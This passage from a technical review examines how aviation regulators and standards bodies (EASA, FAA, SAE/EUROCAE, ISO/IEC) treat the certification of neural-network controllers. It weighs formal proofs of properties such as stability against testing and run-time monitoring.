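Aviation authorities assign each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more rigorous evidence. For conventional software, formal proof already counts toward certification. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that the software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 opened certification to formal methods in the 2010s, and that proofs about individual software functions can replace some unit tests.

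This matters for a neural network controller because its monitor and backup controller can be conventional software. An engineer can therefore claim credit for proofs about their code today. The network itself has no settled route, as the table shows:

| Document | Status | Formal proof about the network | Adapting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposed rules | Guidance in use, rules proposed | Permitted; the credit it earns is not settled | Outside the initial scope |
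| SAE and EUROCAE's ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Not listed as a requirement in the committee's 2025 summary | Excluded |
| FAA's roadmap | Strategy, with approvals agreed project by project | Not required; credit would have to be agreed for each project | Research topic |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | The subject of the standard, which is voluntary | Each change of weights needs a new proof |

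In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the European and American approaches. They work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in a workable process. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known correct outputs, and will not accept them in items at level A or B. EASA also expects a measurable bound on how well a network generalises beyond its training data, and evidence that moving the network to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. It is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance.

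EASA and Collins tested that idea in a joint project. Their report, *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), concludes that formal methods can support some certification objectives, including a network's "stability" and robustness. Stability here concerns how the model responds to small changes, not the behavior of a controlled plant. The demonstration network estimated the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The project also found that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

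The rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. Reinforcement learning is usually done in simulation before delivery and produces a fixed network, so this extension does not by itself allow networks that learn in flight.

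In September EASA (2026) told other aviation authorities about its approach. The paper lists requirements, verification, robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence, but does not mention formal proof. It also covers AI-based tools, which need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on their output without independent verification. A language model that drafts formal requirements would presumably fall under this rule unless someone checked every draft.

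SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly developing one for machine learning. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its first issue will cover non-adaptive supervised learning up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that the hazard assessment assigns a higher level. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

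These limits exclude most of the controllers in the earlier sections. Loss of control of an airliner is catastrophic, so its primary flight controls belong at level A. The controllers with stability proofs also fit poorly into "supervised learning", because they were trained to reduce violations of a Lyapunov condition rather than to match known correct commands. A network that imitates an existing controller fits better, if its function is at level C or below.

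The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, identifies where the usual process fails for neural networks. Engineers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and trace each piece of code back to them. With a neural network, the weights take the place of the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace them to the general ones. Conventional methods can still show that the software computes the network correctly. The roadmap suggests that new methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, along with extensive stress testing.

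For now, the FAA uses a document called an issue paper to settle what evidence each project must provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The trial was deliberately low-risk, because the function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. Collins first described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results. The FAA approved the agreed method of compliance but did not reduce the assurance required for the network.

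The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, a fixed network, from "learning" AI, an adapting one. Since nobody can qualify every version of an adapting network, the evidence has to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says adapting networks may require new regulations, such as for continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA also has reservations about the joint standard, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about six characteristics of the network, including its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input. A proved Lipschitz constant would be direct evidence of sensitivity, but expected error is statistical and has to be estimated from data.

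**ISO/IEC 24029-2** is an international standard that describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It applies to any industry and becomes binding only if a contract or regulator adopts it. Like the EASA project, it uses "stability" to mean a property of the network's outputs over a set of inputs, so proving that property does not show that a closed loop is stable.

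### How much weight proofs should carry

The case for relying mainly on proofs starts from the limits of testing. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Experience with less critical uses is not enough either. A million hours without a failure shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is at most three per million hours, which is 3,000 times the acceptable rate.

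Conventional software avoids this problem because certifiers rely on a disciplined process and on measures such as how much of the code the tests run. Cofer pointed out that this last measure reveals little about a neural network. Supporters of proof can also cite its record in avionics. In the industrial practice that Urban and Miné review, one tool proves properties of individual functions on the assumption that pointers are valid, another proves that they are valid, and a third compiles the program without introducing errors. Each tool justifies an assumption that another one needs, as the branches of an assurance case should.

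Sceptics reply that this software had requirements precise enough for a proof. Nobody can write down precisely which images show a runway. Urban and Miné themselves note that model checking results hold for the model, not for the original system. The F-15's adaptive controller had a proof that its errors stayed bounded, but pilots still found the aircraft harder to fly with a jammed stabilator. According to the roadmap, engineers may also be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which makes the usual failure analysis difficult.

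They would therefore put more effort into testing, monitoring and restricted use. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce the risk, and recommends new standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The FAA wants to start with low-risk functions and with vehicles such as small drones. It says level D may be appropriate for these vehicles even when a failure could cause loss of control.

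Proof is still needed alongside monitoring, because no test can try every state from which the backup may have to take over. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for some controllers than for others. A stability proof does not address the largest doubts about a controller that relies on a runway camera, which concern the images. For a small drone that measures its own position and speed, engineers can write the requirements in terms of those measurements and test the model against real flights, and a proof then removes much of the remaining doubt.

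Kurd and Kelly hold that a highly critical network needs both analysis and testing, which leaves open how to divide the work. The small controller suggests that the proof can establish that a total disturbance of 0.2 is tolerable from every permitted state, which no number of tests could do, and the tests can then concentrate on whether the real disturbance stays below 0.2.
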